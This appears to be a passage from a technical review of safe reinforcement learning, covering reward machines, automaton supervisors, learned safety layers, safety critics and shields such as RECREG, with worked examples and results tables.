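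A reward machine needs a labelling function, the counterpart of the translation function, which identifies the events that have occurred. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, point out that most methods for learning a reward machine from experience assume these labels are always correct, and that errors lead to wrong machines. Their method estimates how likely each event is and learns a machine that best fits the more certain records. Agents using this method did about as well as agents with handcrafted machines, and better than agents with a recurrent network as memory.

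### The pick-up task

Raman and colleagues test their algorithm on a grid where an agent has to collect items 1, 2 and 3 in order and return to its starting point. The agent may not make a U-turn, which they define as two left turns or two right turns in a row. Each turn also moves the agent one cell. Picking up or dropping an item doesn't change the state of the U-turn automaton, so the sequence "left, pick up, left" is still forbidden. Moving forward between the two turns makes them legal.

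An agent carrying all three items may accidentally drop item 1, which is an uncontrollable event. It must then drop items 2 and 3 and pick up all three again in order. A second automaton enforces this by permitting only one action at each of the next five steps. In the classical theory, a supervisor can't force an event, but *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) extends the theory to allow this. A reinforcement learning agent has to act at every step, so permitting only one action has much the same effect as forcing it.

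The reward machine encodes the original pick-up order. The agent loses 10 points per step at first, 8 after collecting item 1, 6 after item 2 and 1 after item 3. If it collects the items in the wrong order, it loses 20 points per step from then on. The order is therefore a soft constraint, although the supervisor could have enforced it too, because picking up an item is a controllable action.

Training lasted 500,000 episodes of at most 60 steps. At the end, when the agent still chose about 2 per cent of its actions at random, it completed the task in about 95 per cent of episodes. With the random choices turned off, it completed the task optimally every time.

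These results show that Q-learning can find the best policy on a small grid while a supervisor removes actions. Raman and colleagues don't report results for an agent trained with penalties instead of a supervisor, or with no rule at all, so we can't tell whether the supervisor made learning faster or slower. They also don't report how often the accidental drop occurred.

### When a rule hides the best policy

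Disabling actions may prevent the agent from discovering which are best. Q-learning is guaranteed to learn the correct action values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A fixed ban on an action in some state makes this impossible, but a rule about sequences may not, because whether it forbids the action can depend on how the agent reached the state.

Chen's main theorem is that, in a deterministic environment, supervision preserves optimality if and only if the rule *covers* the environment. A rule covers the environment if, for every non-goal state s and every action a, some permitted sequence leads to s and can continue with a. Preserving optimality here means that every action in every non-goal state keeps a positive probability of being tried, so the agent can still learn the estimates it would have learned without the rule.

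To check the condition, the designer builds the product of the environment and the automaton. For each environment state, the designer then lists the actions that the supervisor permits in at least one reachable product state containing it. If an action is missing from the list, the agent can never try it in that environment state.

Chen gives two examples on a four-by-four grid, where the agent starts at the top left and the goal is at the bottom right. The first rule forbids two right moves in a row, so an agent that has just moved right from the starting cell can't move right again. But if it reaches the same cell by going down, right and up, it can then move right. The other cells can also be reached by routes that allow a right move, so the rule covers the grid. The second rule permits a right move only immediately after a down move. No down move ends in the top row, so the agent can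 never move right there, and the rule doesn't cover the grid.

The second rule still allows a best route. The agent can reach the goal in six moves, the fewest possible, by going down, right, down, right, down, right. When the condition fails, some estimates may never become correct, but the best route from the start may still be available.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose a corridor has cells 0 to 3, and the agent starts in cell 0 with the goal in cell 3. The agent can go left, go right or wait, and it loses one point at each step. Without a rule, the agent does best by going right three times, losing 3 points. The table shows when two rules would let the agent move right.

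| Cell | Rule A: never right twice in a row | Rule B: right only immediately after left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at the start | after a left move into the wall |
| 1 | after a wait | never |
| 2 | after a wait | the agent can't reach this cell |

Rule B removes every policy that reaches the goal, including the best one. From cell 1, the agent can only wait or go back to cell 0. Because the agent always has a permitted action, pruning the automaton alone would not reveal the problem, which appears only in the product of the automaton and the corridor.

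Rule A covers the corridor, so Chen's theorem applies. The agent can learn that going right is best in every cell and that doing so from the start loses 3 points. But while the rule is in force, its best sequence is right, wait, right, wait, right, which loses 5 points. The theorem guarantees what the agent can learn about the unrestricted task, not the reward it can earn under supervision. If the designer removes the supervisor, the agent will go straight to the goal and break the rule.

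This is the right outcome for a temporary rule. Chen's example is a wheeled robot with a faulty motor that is more likely to break down if the robot turns right twice in a row. Once the motor is repaired, the robot should be free to make those turns. The separate tables that Raman and colleagues use are better suited to a permanent rule. In the corridor, they would let the agent learn to wait after each right move and to expect a cost of 5.

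That agent still needs its supervisor after training, as do some of the Atari agents that trained with a filter. If its table started at zero, the second right move, which it never tried, still has a value of zero, and every permitted action has a lower value.

Chen's condition is also hard to check in practice. The designer needs a complete model of a deterministic environment, and the supervisor must be able to disable every action. Without such a model, the designer can still enforce a rule about the agent's own actions, but won't know in advance whether the agent can learn the best policy.

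## The other approach: learning what is risky from random actions

A supervisor needs a model of the environment to enforce a rule that concerns the agent's surroundings as well as its own actions. Such a model may not exist for a cooling plant or a robot arm. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to learn a small part of it from data. The agent first takes random actions, and a neural network learns how each action changes a measured quantity, such as a temperature, in one step. During the main training, a *safety layer* uses the network's predictions to adjust any action that would push the quantity past its limit, so the designer doesn't have to write down forbidden sequences.

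### A linear model of one step

Dalal and colleagues call the measured quantity a *safety signal*. A data centre has one for each temperature and pressure, and a vehicle has one for its distance from each obstacle. The designer gives each signal a limit C. This is stricter than a limit on expected cost because the signal must not exceed C in any state, including those the agent visits while learning.

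The model predicts the next value of a signal c as

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a,

where s is the present state, s′ the next one, and a the action, which may be a list of numbers such as motor forces. The network computes g(s), a list of the same length, whose entries say how sensitive the signal is to each part of the action. The prediction is linear in the action but not in the state, so the same push can matter more in one place than in another.

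Training minimizes the network's squared prediction errors and requires only records of a state, an action and the state that followed. The records can come from any policy, which is convenient because the logs of a real plant usually mix the decisions of several operators and control programs. For each task in the experiments, the agent ran 1,000 episodes, starting each in a random place and taking uniformly random actions. A network with a single layer of 10 neurons was enough, and training it further during reinforcement learning brought no benefit.

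### The smallest correction

The safety layer looks for the action closest to the policy's proposal μ that keeps every predicted signal within its limit. In general this is an optimisation problem that a program has to solve at every step. Dalal and colleagues assume that at most one limit forces a correction at a time, and the solution then shrinks to a formula:

λ = max(0, (g · μ + c − C) / (g · g)),
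a* = μ − λg.

The numerator is the amount by which the signal would exceed its limit. If there are several signals, the layer uses the one with the largest λ.

Suppose a ball is at position 0.88, the limit is 0.90, the sensitivity is 0.1 and the policy proposes an action of 0.5.

1. The predicted position is 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.93, which is 0.03 too far.
2. λ is 0.03 / 0.1² = 3.
3. The corrected action is 0.5 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.2.
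4. The new prediction is 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.90, exactly the limit.

A proposal of 0.1 would have passed unchanged. The Atari action filter works down a ranked list of actions, which is impossible when there are infinitely many. The safety layer instead computes a substitute action directly. Dalal and colleagues also tried a network that took the action as an ordinary input. Correcting an action with it required running gradient descent at every step, which was slow and numerically unstable.

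The assumption about limits fails in a corner, where two walls can matter at once. The designer can treat the distance to the nearer wall as a single signal, or check each combination of limits if there are few. Corners caused no trouble in the experiments.

The equation also has no term for changes that happen by themselves, a restriction the paper doesn't discuss. When the action is zero, it always predicts that the signal will stay the same. This suits a ball whose velocity is the action, but not a spaceship that keeps drifting with its engines off or a server room that warms up when nobody cools it.

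For example, suppose a ship must stay below 0.95, the wall is at 1, and full thrust changes the ship's speed by 0.002 per step. The ship is coasting at 0.01 per step and has reached 0.945. The model predicts no movement, so the layer does nothing and the ship moves to 0.955. The formula then gives its first correction, a reverse thrust of 2.5, but the engine can deliver at most 1. At full reverse the ship stops at 0.975. At twice the initial speed, it would have hit the wall. Dalal and colleagues allow for inertia by placing each limit short of the real boundary, but the designer has to know how much room the agent needs to stop.

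### Ball and Spaceship

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In the two Ball tasks, the agent sets the velocity of a ball that has to stay near a moving target, in one dimension or three. The ball may be anywhere between 0 and 1 in each direction, and the layer's limits are at 0.1 and 0.9. In the two Spaceship tasks, the agent fires thrusters to reach a fixed target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena, and the layer's limits are 0.05 from the walls. If the ball leaves its region or the ship touches a wall, the episode ends immediately and counts as a violation.

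The agents learned by deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method whose policy network outputs an action instead of probabilities. With the safety layer, the agents committed no violations on any of the 10 seeds in any of the four tasks. The counts come from evaluation episodes, one after each training episode, so they are slightly indirect evidence of violations during exploration.

The layer also made learning much faster. In the Spaceship tasks, only the agents with the layer learned to reach the target. The others kept hitting a wall and starting again, so they rarely came across the reward. The Atari filters had little effect on scores, perhaps because dithering, unlike hitting a wall, doesn't end the episode.

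For comparison, Dalal and colleagues trained agents with penalties for coming too close to a boundary. They tried six widths for the penalised zone, and with every width a substantial share of episodes still ended in a violation. The best width varied between tasks with no clear pattern. They kept the size of the penalty fixed at 1 point in Ball and 1,000 in Spaceship, matching the scale of the reward. Because the Atari and robot experiments showed how much that size can matter, these results rule out only the penalties tested.

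The paper describes the penalties as harmful in Spaceship because the agents' returns became strongly negative. The task itself gives 1,000 points for reaching the target and nothing otherwise, so a negative return must include the penalties. A negative return therefore doesn't show that the penalised agents reached the target less often than the plain ones, which also failed to learn the task.

### A more accurate model, but a worse layer

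Dalal and colleagues tried a second way of collecting training data, in which the agent picked one random action at the start of each episode and repeated it throughout. The network trained on this data predicted the signal more accurately, but the safety layer built on that network worked less well. They conclude that the data must be exploratory, and that a low prediction error doesn't guarantee a good safety layer.

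A likely reason is that the layer needs to know what would happen under a different action. Suppose a ball in three dimensions moves with velocity (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the signal is its position in the first direction, which rises by 0.05 per step. The true sensitivities are (0.1, 0, 0), but (0, 0.1, 0) gives the same prediction for this action. If the agent repeats its action for the whole episode, the action can be inferred from the ball's velocity, so the data contain no other action in a similar state. A network with the wrong sensitivities would still predict these data perfectly, but the layer would slow the ball in the wrong direction.

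This casts some doubt on the plan to train on logs from real plants, because operators don't act at random. They tend to respond to the same situation in the same way, so their actions are correlated with the state, much as the repeated actions were. Dalal and colleagues leave other kinds of training data to future work.

### Why the one-step model misses dithering

In the corridor example, moving right from cell 4 is forbidden only if the agent got there by going left, right, left. A model that receives only the cell number can't learn this rule, however much data it has. It also has no signal to predict, because no sensor measures dithering.

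The designer could create such a signal by adding the recent moves to the state and counting the moves in the current alternating run, with a limit of 3. After left, right, left, the signal is 3, and any push to the right would raise it to 4. If the network has learned that pushing right raises the signal, the formula reduces every such push to zero, regardless of the sensitivity's size. The layer then prevents dithering, but only because the designer worked out what to count. An automaton with eight states stores the same information.

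One could instead try to learn the rule from examples by marking each dithering sequence in the random data as bad. With n equally likely actions, there are n⁴ possible sequences of four moves, so the chance that a four-move window is either left, right, left, right or right, left, right, left is 2/n⁴.

| Number of actions | Chance per four-step window | Expected examples in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps |
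|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | about 12,100 |
| 4 | 0.78% | about 760 |
| 18 (the full Atari set) | 0.0019% | about 2 |

With 18 actions, the network would have two examples to learn from. If the rule required eight alternating moves instead of four, the chance of producing an example at random would fall to about one in 5.5 billion. An automaton needs no examples, and its size grows only linearly with the length of the forbidden sequence. Examples are not scarce for a physical signal such as temperature or distance, because every random step shows how the signal responds, even when the limit is far away.

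### The two approaches compared

| | Automaton | Safety layer |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the knowledge | the designer, who writes the sequences and the translation function | the designer, who picks signals and limits; random actions supply the rest |
| What must be observable | whatever determines the token | the safety signal, at every step |
| Violations while learning | none with a filter, if some action is always permitted | none in the four tests, but only after the random phase |
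| Memory of the past | the automaton state | none, unless the designer adds it to the state |
| Continuous actions | need translating into tokens, and a filter needs a substitute action | handled directly |
| Guarantee | certain, for the rule as written | only as good as the predictions |
| Unforeseen cases | unlisted sequences pass | predictions may be wrong in unfamiliar states |

The safety layer's record of zero violations starts after the random phase. Nothing protected the agent during those 1,000 episodes. An episode ended early whenever the agent crossed a boundary, and the paper doesn't report how often that happened. Crossing a boundary is harmless in a simulator. For a real plant, Dalal and colleagues suggest a cautious limit and a backup controller that takes over when the plant reaches it. A filter for sequences of the agent's own actions works from the first step because it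 needs no training.

The two guarantees also fail differently. An automaton filter never lets a listed sequence through, but the rule may not capture what the designer meant, or the translation function may produce the wrong token. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, notes that guarantees for methods that restrict exploration depend on how closely the abstraction matches reality, and that a close match is hard to achieve when a robot handles objects. When the rule or token is wrong, the filter fails by not intervening. A safety layer, by contrast, can replace the agent's action with a worse one. If the signal is at 0.91, the limit is 0.90 and the network has learned a sensitivity of −0.1 where the true value is 0.1, the layer changes a zero action to 0.1, which pushes the signal further above the limit.

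The layer covers every sequence of actions that reaches the limit, including those nobody thought of. The dithering automaton misses an agent that pauses between moves, but the layer makes a correction when a server room overheats, whichever actions heated it. The layer can also work out which action to avoid. An automaton that reads the distance to a hazard can register a collision, but it would have to know how the robot moves to block the action that causes one. Quint and colleagues acknowledge this and point to Dalal's method for rules where avoiding a violation requires knowing the dynamics.

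Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, argue more broadly for learning what is risky. People can easily recognise that a robot has fallen over or dropped an object, but find it hard to specify in advance all the conditions that lead there, and hand-written rules don't carry over to new robots and surroundings. This is a good argument when the risk is a fall or a collision, but a weaker one for dithering, where the bad outcome is the action sequence itself and the designer can write it down in one line.

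### From one step to eventual failure

Predicting one step ahead is not enough when a failure shows in the signal only after the agent can no longer avoid it. Researchers therefore also train networks to predict failures several steps ahead, an idea that predates the safety layer. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) addresses a problem with deep Q-networks. Once an agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, its recent experience no longer contains examples of it, so the network gradually forgets that the catastrophe is bad and the agent repeats it.

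Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next k steps. It trains on equal numbers of states from two permanent stores, one of states that came shortly before a catastrophe and one of safe states. A high estimate for a state lowers the agent's learning target. In the Atari games Seaquest and Asteroids, where losing a life counted as a catastrophe, the method raised the reward. It also reduced catastrophes in Asteroids. The method seemed not to help when k was too small, because the warning came only once the catastrophe was inevitable.

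The agent has to experience catastrophes before the fear model can predict them. An automaton's rule is there from the start and isn't lost during training, although a policy trained with only a penalty might still drift from it. Unlike the dense cost in the Atari experiments, the fear penalty is not reversed later. It applies at every step in a dangerous state, so it can change which policy is best. Lipton and colleagues prove that the loss is small if the best policy rarely visits such states. A racing driver who has to pass close to the barrier would not meet that condition.

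Srinivasan and colleagues replaced the fixed number of steps with a *safety critic*, which estimates the discounted probability that the agent will ever fail. It follows the rule

Q(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure, and otherwise γ × the average of Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state, a′ the next action and γ a discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a failure that is certain to happen in five steps has a value of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The agent first trains in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator. It then learns the real task, and the critic removes any action whose risk is above a threshold.

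Random actions were ideal for training Dalal's one-step model, but they make a safety critic overestimate risk. The immediate effect of a push doesn't depend on what the agent does afterwards, but the chance of an eventual fall does, so a careful step near a ledge looks dangerous if the agent keeps moving at random. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on the behaviour of a policy that the critic already restricts. In tests on navigation, a walking robot and a robot hand, they report substantially fewer failures than earlier methods while learning new tasks.

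*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) has one policy that pursues the task and a recovery policy that only tries to reduce the risk. It uses the critic to decide when the recovery policy should take over. Before training, both the critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded violations. People can stage these violations under supervision, for example by steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle.

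Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by the number of successes per violation. Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the best earlier method in six simulated tasks. It did three times better on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, though with only three runs per method. Performance dropped sharply without recorded violations, but 1,000 recorded steps were enough in a task where the standard set had 20,000.

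Violations still occurred, and in most tasks the recovery policy was already in control when they did, so the critic had detected the danger but the agent couldn't escape it. Such situations are the learned method's equivalent of dead ends, but the designer can't find them by pruning a table.

With the Atari filters, it was unclear whether the agent should remember the action it proposed or the one that replaced it. Recovery RL tried both options. Its task policy normally learns from the proposed action, paired with the outcome of the recovery action. When the researchers stored the executed action instead, the agent rarely completed the task, because it never learned what its proposals led to.

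### Learned risk estimates in 2025 and 2026

More recent work tries to add guarantees to learned estimates. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) argues that a filter like Dalal's can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration, because it corrects unsafe actions but doesn't help the agent find out which untried ones are safe. The paper's agent learns a model of the environment and estimates how uncertain that model is. It first explores where the model is least certain, using only policies that would be safe even under the worst plausible version of the environment, and then maximises the reward. It must start with at least one policy known to be safe.

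Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) build on such a known policy, which may be slow and cautious, in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. At each step, their program adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes its proposed action and then switches to the cautious policy. If the total exceeds the budget, the cautious policy takes over. This happens, for example, when the agent has used 6 of a budget of 10 and the estimate is 5. In an experiment with five seeds on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres, the agent earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within its budget throughout learning.

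Wendl and colleagues' guarantee holds with high probability if the model's uncertainty is well calibrated, the cautious policy is safe, and the environment changes smoothly, with known bounds. It covers the expected cost per episode, so it doesn't rule out individual collisions. They list constraints on particular states as an open problem. An automaton filter's guarantee covers only the listed sequences, but it has no probability of error.

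Guarantees of this kind always depend on something the designer knew beforehand. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) note that nobody can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about the environment. Their method samples plausible environments from the learned model and requires the policy to be safe in all of them. The proof can require a very large number of samples, but in practice they use far fewer.

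Another weakness is that the cost estimates can be too low. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) corrects for this and reports significantly fewer violations in Safety Gym. Adding a constant to the estimate as a safety margin is less reliable. When the researchers tried this, a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

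Dalal's formula is still in use. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, call one-step constraints short-sighted and combine the formula with a critic that predicts whether a four-legged robot will stay upright for the next H steps. Their version includes the term that Dalal's equation lacks, so it accounts for changes that would happen regardless of the robot's action. In simulation, the robot coped better with pushes, noisy actions and uneven ground than robots with a one-step safety layer or no safety layer. The best horizon was 25 steps, or half a second. At 50 steps the critic became too cautious, and performance tended to fall.

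Ju and colleagues train several critics and weaken the correction when the critics disagree. They replace the denominator g · g with g · g + σ²/k, where σ is the spread of the critics' predictions and k is a constant. In the ball example, an extra term of 0.01 would halve the correction, giving an action of 0.35 instead of 0.2 and a predicted position of 0.915, which is past the limit. The layer therefore corrects less in the unfamiliar situations where a mistake is most likely. Using the more pessimistic critics for the safety estimate partly offsets this.

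Other safety layers can also fail in unfamiliar situations. *CALOS* (2026) describes one designed to keep a simulated quadrotor from tilting more than 60 degrees. Under normal conditions, one version had no violations. When the quadrotor started far from its intended path, as it never had in training, another version exceeded the limit for at most three steps in a row at the start of the flight.

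Bagci, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics*, keep the closed-form correction but calculate the constraint instead of learning it. Their robot fits pegs, gears and nuts, and must not press harder than 5 newtons. The force depends on a controller whose equations the designers know, so the layer uses those equations to calculate the permitted range of actions at every step. The robot learns only how to move the parts into place, which nobody can write down.

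The robot completed between 90 and 98 per cent of attempts within the force limit. The guarantee covers the force that the controller commands, as long as some permitted action exists. Separate calibration runs link the commanded force to the force that the wrist sensor measures. Training with the layer, rather than adding it afterwards, raised the success rate by 38 percentage points for gears and 42 for nuts, a far larger effect than in Atari.

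## Combining an automaton with a learned estimate of risk

Watching only the agent's own actions is not enough to enforce some rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank with an inlet valve that the agent can open or close every second. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in position for at least three seconds after each change.

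A small automaton can monitor the valve rule because the rule concerns only the agent's actions, but the water level also depends on flows that the agent doesn't control. An action filter that looks one step ahead would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres, because the level can reach at most 99 litres a second later. The valve rule then forbids closing the valve so soon, and leaving it open for another second could raise the level to 101 litres, which would break the rule on water level.

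### Solving a safety game

To avoid such traps, a shield has to plan ahead, which requires a model of what the water might do. The designer supplies this model as a second automaton, the *abstraction*. It reads the actions and some coarse observations, and rules out only what can't happen, such as a rise of 5 litres in one second. It contains no probabilities and can omit anything irrelevant to the rule, such as the heater's energy use.

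The product of the two automata defines a *safety game*. In each round, the environment picks any observation that the abstraction allows, and the agent picks an action. The agent wins if it never reaches a violating state. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state in such a game as safe if the agent has a strategy that keeps it in safe states whatever the environment does. The shield permits the actions that are certain to lead to safe states. Finding these actions is much like pruning a supervisor when some events are uncontrollable.

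The game for the tank has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the level gets too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

Alshiekh's group proves that the agent always has a permitted action and never breaks the rule, provided the abstraction is correct. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, a violation could follow whatever the agent did next. Neither guarantee applies if the real tank fills faster than the abstraction allows.

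Their main experiments used grid worlds. In one, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The program computed the shield in two seconds. The shielded robot broke no rules and tended to learn faster, while an unshielded robot with a large penalty never reached the maximum reward. In another grid, with a moving opponent, the robot found the best path only when it offered the shield three ranked actions and received no punishment for rejected ones. Both grids came with an exact model, so these results don't show how well a coarse abstraction would work.

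Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model their method's main downside, and argue that a model is unavoidable when the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment. Like Ramadge and Wonham's supervisors, their shield also doesn't account for probabilities. If every move carries even a tiny risk, the agent can't win the game, so the shield can't permit any action.

### The probability of reaching a violating state

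RECREG, the method of Goodall and Belardinelli, estimates how likely a violation is instead of checking whether one is possible. The designer chooses a limit ε, for example 1 per cent, and the agent has to maximise its reward while keeping the probability of ever breaking the rule below that limit. The automaton defines what counts as a violation, so the probability of breaking the rule is the probability of reaching a product state whose automaton part is the violating state.

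One of their test environments is a grid with bombs, where the agent's action fails one time in ten and a different random action replaces it. Under one rule, an agent that enters a bomb cell must stay there for one more step. Every sequence satisfies the formula printed for this rule, so the program must have enforced something else, presumably the description in words. The table gives approximate risks for an isolated bomb, assuming that the agent acts as carefully as possible afterwards and that no later action fails.

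| Position | Automaton state | Action | Risk of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| on the bomb | just entered | stay | 10% |
| on the bomb | has stayed one step | leave | 0% |
| beside the bomb | no duty pending | enter | 0.9 × 10% = 9% |
| beside the bomb | no duty pending | walk away | 2.5% × 10% = 0.25% |

In the top two rows the agent is in the same cell, and only the automaton state explains the difference in risk. But we can't work out from the automaton alone that entering the bomb cell is 36 times as risky as walking away from it, because that ratio depends on how often the agent slips.

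RECREG trains two policies on the product states. The task policy maximises reward, and the *backup policy* minimises the probability of a violation. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy for the rest of the episode. The *safe set* for an action contains all product states in which this risk is below a threshold. The agent takes the proposed action if the current product state is in that set, and otherwise the backup policy chooses the action. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the agent could walk away from the bomb but not step onto it.

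Recovery RL also has a second policy that takes over in dangerous states, but its critic estimates risk assuming the task policy will keep acting, so a reckless task policy can make ordinary states look dangerous. RECREG's estimate depends only on whether a careful agent could still stay safe. It also applies no discount before a violation, so a violation 50 steps away counts as much as one 5 steps away, and the estimate is a true probability.

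The automaton in RECREG reads labels of environment states, not actions, so the designer would first have to add the agent's last move to the environment state to forbid a sequence such as left, right, left, right.

### Dividing the risk over an episode

When the risk limit covers a whole episode, the shield needs a rule for how much risk to accept at each step. The simplest rule is to divide the limit equally, so a limit of 1 per cent over 100 steps allows 0.01 per cent a step. For episodes without a fixed end, the allowance can shrink with each step. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest 6ε/(π²(t+1)²) for step t, where ε is the limit for the episode and t starts at 0. These allowances add up to ε over infinitely many steps. With ε at 1 per cent, the first step gets 0.61 per cent, the second 0.15 per cent and the hundredth 0.00006 per cent.

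Their central theorem is that the shielded agent keeps the rule with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the task policy proposes. It has three conditions:

- the shield's risk checks are correct;
- the allowances add up to at most ε;
- from every starting state, the backup policy alone would break the rule with probability below ε.

The proof adds up the allowances. Whenever the task policy acts, the risk of a later violation under the backup policy is below that step's allowance, so the total risk should stay below ε.

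This argument leaves out the risk that the agent runs while the backup policy is in control. Suppose that every action in the first step has a 0.9 per cent chance of causing a violation, and that the agent can avoid all violations afterwards. With ε at 1 per cent and 100 equal allowances, all three conditions hold. The backup policy chooses the first action, because 0.9 per cent is above the allowance, but the agent still runs that risk. In the other 99 steps, the task policy may choose actions with risks of just under 0.01 per cent each. The total risk can therefore reach nearly 1.9 per cent, almost twice the limit.

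The valid bound on risk is the backup policy's risk at the start plus all the allowances. A designer can therefore repair the guarantee by subtracting that starting risk from the budget before dividing the rest into allowances. The problem also disappears if the starting risk is no larger than the first allowance.

Equal allowances are usually too strict, because the agent can't carry over what it didn't use at safer steps. Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a running budget, from which the shield subtracts only the chance of an immediate violation at each step. If an agent has 1 per cent left and completes a step with an immediate risk of 0.2 per cent without a violation, it has about 0.8 per cent left.

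### Known dynamics, estimated dynamics and no model

The theorem requires correct risk checks, and RECREG has three modes that differ in how the shield makes them.

| Mode | Source of the risk estimate | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| exact | known transition probabilities | from the first step of training |
| model-based | counts of observed transitions | with high probability, after enough visits to every state and action |
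| model-free | a table of risks learned directly | only in the limit of unlimited training |

In exact mode, a program computes the backup policy and the safe sets before training starts. The agent still has to learn the rewards, but it can stay within the risk limit throughout training.

In model-based mode, the shield estimates each transition probability from how often the transition has occurred, then calculates the chance of a violation within H steps. This works only if any action that is too risky in the long run already exceeds its risk allowance within H steps. The number of visits required for each state and action grows with (H/ε′)² times the number of states, where ε′ is the tolerated error. For Mini Pacman, a test environment with 8,124 states, the reported settings of H = 20 and ε′ = 0.0005 imply more than 200 trillion visits for every state and action, ignoring constants. This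 bound is a worst case, and a decent estimate may need far less data, but no experiment collects nearly enough data for the guarantee to apply.

In model-free mode, the agent learns the probability of a violation within H steps the same way it learns ordinary action values, and the shield compares this estimate with the allowance. If the estimates start at zero, the shield allows every action until violations raise them. The convergence proof also requires the agent to keep trying every action, as is usual for Q-learning, but the shield can prevent this. If the agent overestimates an action's risk early on, the shield may block that action permanently.

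The task policy also has to learn not to propose actions that the shield will reject. When the shield rejects an action, RECREG moves the action's estimated value towards zero. If rewards are never negative, zero is the lowest possible value, so the policy stops proposing the action. The proof assumes non-negative rewards, but in the paper's Media Streaming environment all rewards are zero or negative. The agent there must keep a data buffer from running empty, and it loses a point whenever it requests packets at the fast rate. Zero is therefore the highest possible value, and a rejected action stays attractive to the policy.

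### Replaying one step from every automaton state

The agent can learn more from each step with the technique that Toro Icarte and colleagues use for reward machines. After one real step from s to s′, the program looks up the next automaton state for every possible current one, and updates the estimates for both of RECREG's policies as if each of those transitions had occurred.

With the eight-state dithering automaton from the Atari games, a single move to the right gives eight updates, one for each state. One of these is for the state left 3, where moving right completes the forbidden sequence, so the agent can learn that the fourth move is a violation without ever having dithered. But replay can't teach the agent about parts of the environment it hasn't experienced. An agent that has never stood beside a bomb learns nothing about how often it would slip onto one.

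Keeping the automaton separate from the environment also helps in model-based mode. The larger bomb grid has 225 cells, and its most complicated rule needs a 22-state automaton. Together they make 4,950 product states, but the agent only has to estimate transition probabilities for the 225 cells.

Without replay, the model-free agent in an experiment on this grid converged slowly and kept the rule less often. Q-learning with a fixed penalty also converged more slowly. Goodall and Belardinelli then added two kinds of reward shaping. One penalised the agent for moving towards the violating state, much like Quint's dense cost. It made RECREG slightly unstable, and the Q-learning agent ended up earning no reward. The other was based on the number of automaton transitions needed to return to the start state, and improved both agents. Shaping can therefore affect whether an agent finds the best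 policy, even when in theory it doesn't change which policy is best.

### Results in small environments

Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with other methods in small environments where a table can hold all the estimates. The results below are averages over ten seeds for the last 100 episodes of training. Each entry gives the reward, followed by the probability of keeping the rule for a whole episode. In the bomb grid, the rule requires an agent that steps on a bomb to reach a cell marked M within ten steps and stay there for two steps. In Mini Pacman, the agent earns a point for collecting a piece of food and must never touch the ghost. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) limits the expected cost, and ProbShield is an earlier shield from the same group that also requires the environment's dynamics to be known.

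| Method | Media Streaming | Larger bomb grid | Mini Pacman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no rule | −0.02 / 0.000 | 32.7 / 0.000 | 0.99 / 0.396 |
| Q-learning, fixed penalty | −22.3 / 0.975 | 22.4 / 0.947 | 0.93 / 0.883 |
| CPO | −23.2 / 0.957 | 11.3 / 0.974 | 0.49 / 0.973 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −25.0 / 0.990 | 19.1 / 0.968 | 0.98 / 0.891 |
| RECREG, model-free | −21.7 / 0.961 | 26.5 / 0.979 | 0.91 / 0.894 |
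| RECREG, model-based | −22.9 / 0.985 | 23.2 / 0.996 | 0.06 / 0.984 |
| RECREG, exact | −21.4 / 0.951 | 26.3 / 0.997 | 1.00 / 0.997 |
| ProbShield | −26.0 / 0.990 | 19.0 / 0.985 | 0.97 / 0.993 |

The bomb grid is the best test of an automaton with memory, and RECREG did well there. Even without a model, it earned more reward than every penalty method in the table and kept the rule more often. The paper's results list a target of 0.99 for this grid, but its description of the environment gives 0.975. The model-free agent reached only the lower figure, under this rule and two simpler ones, so it is unclear whether it met its target.

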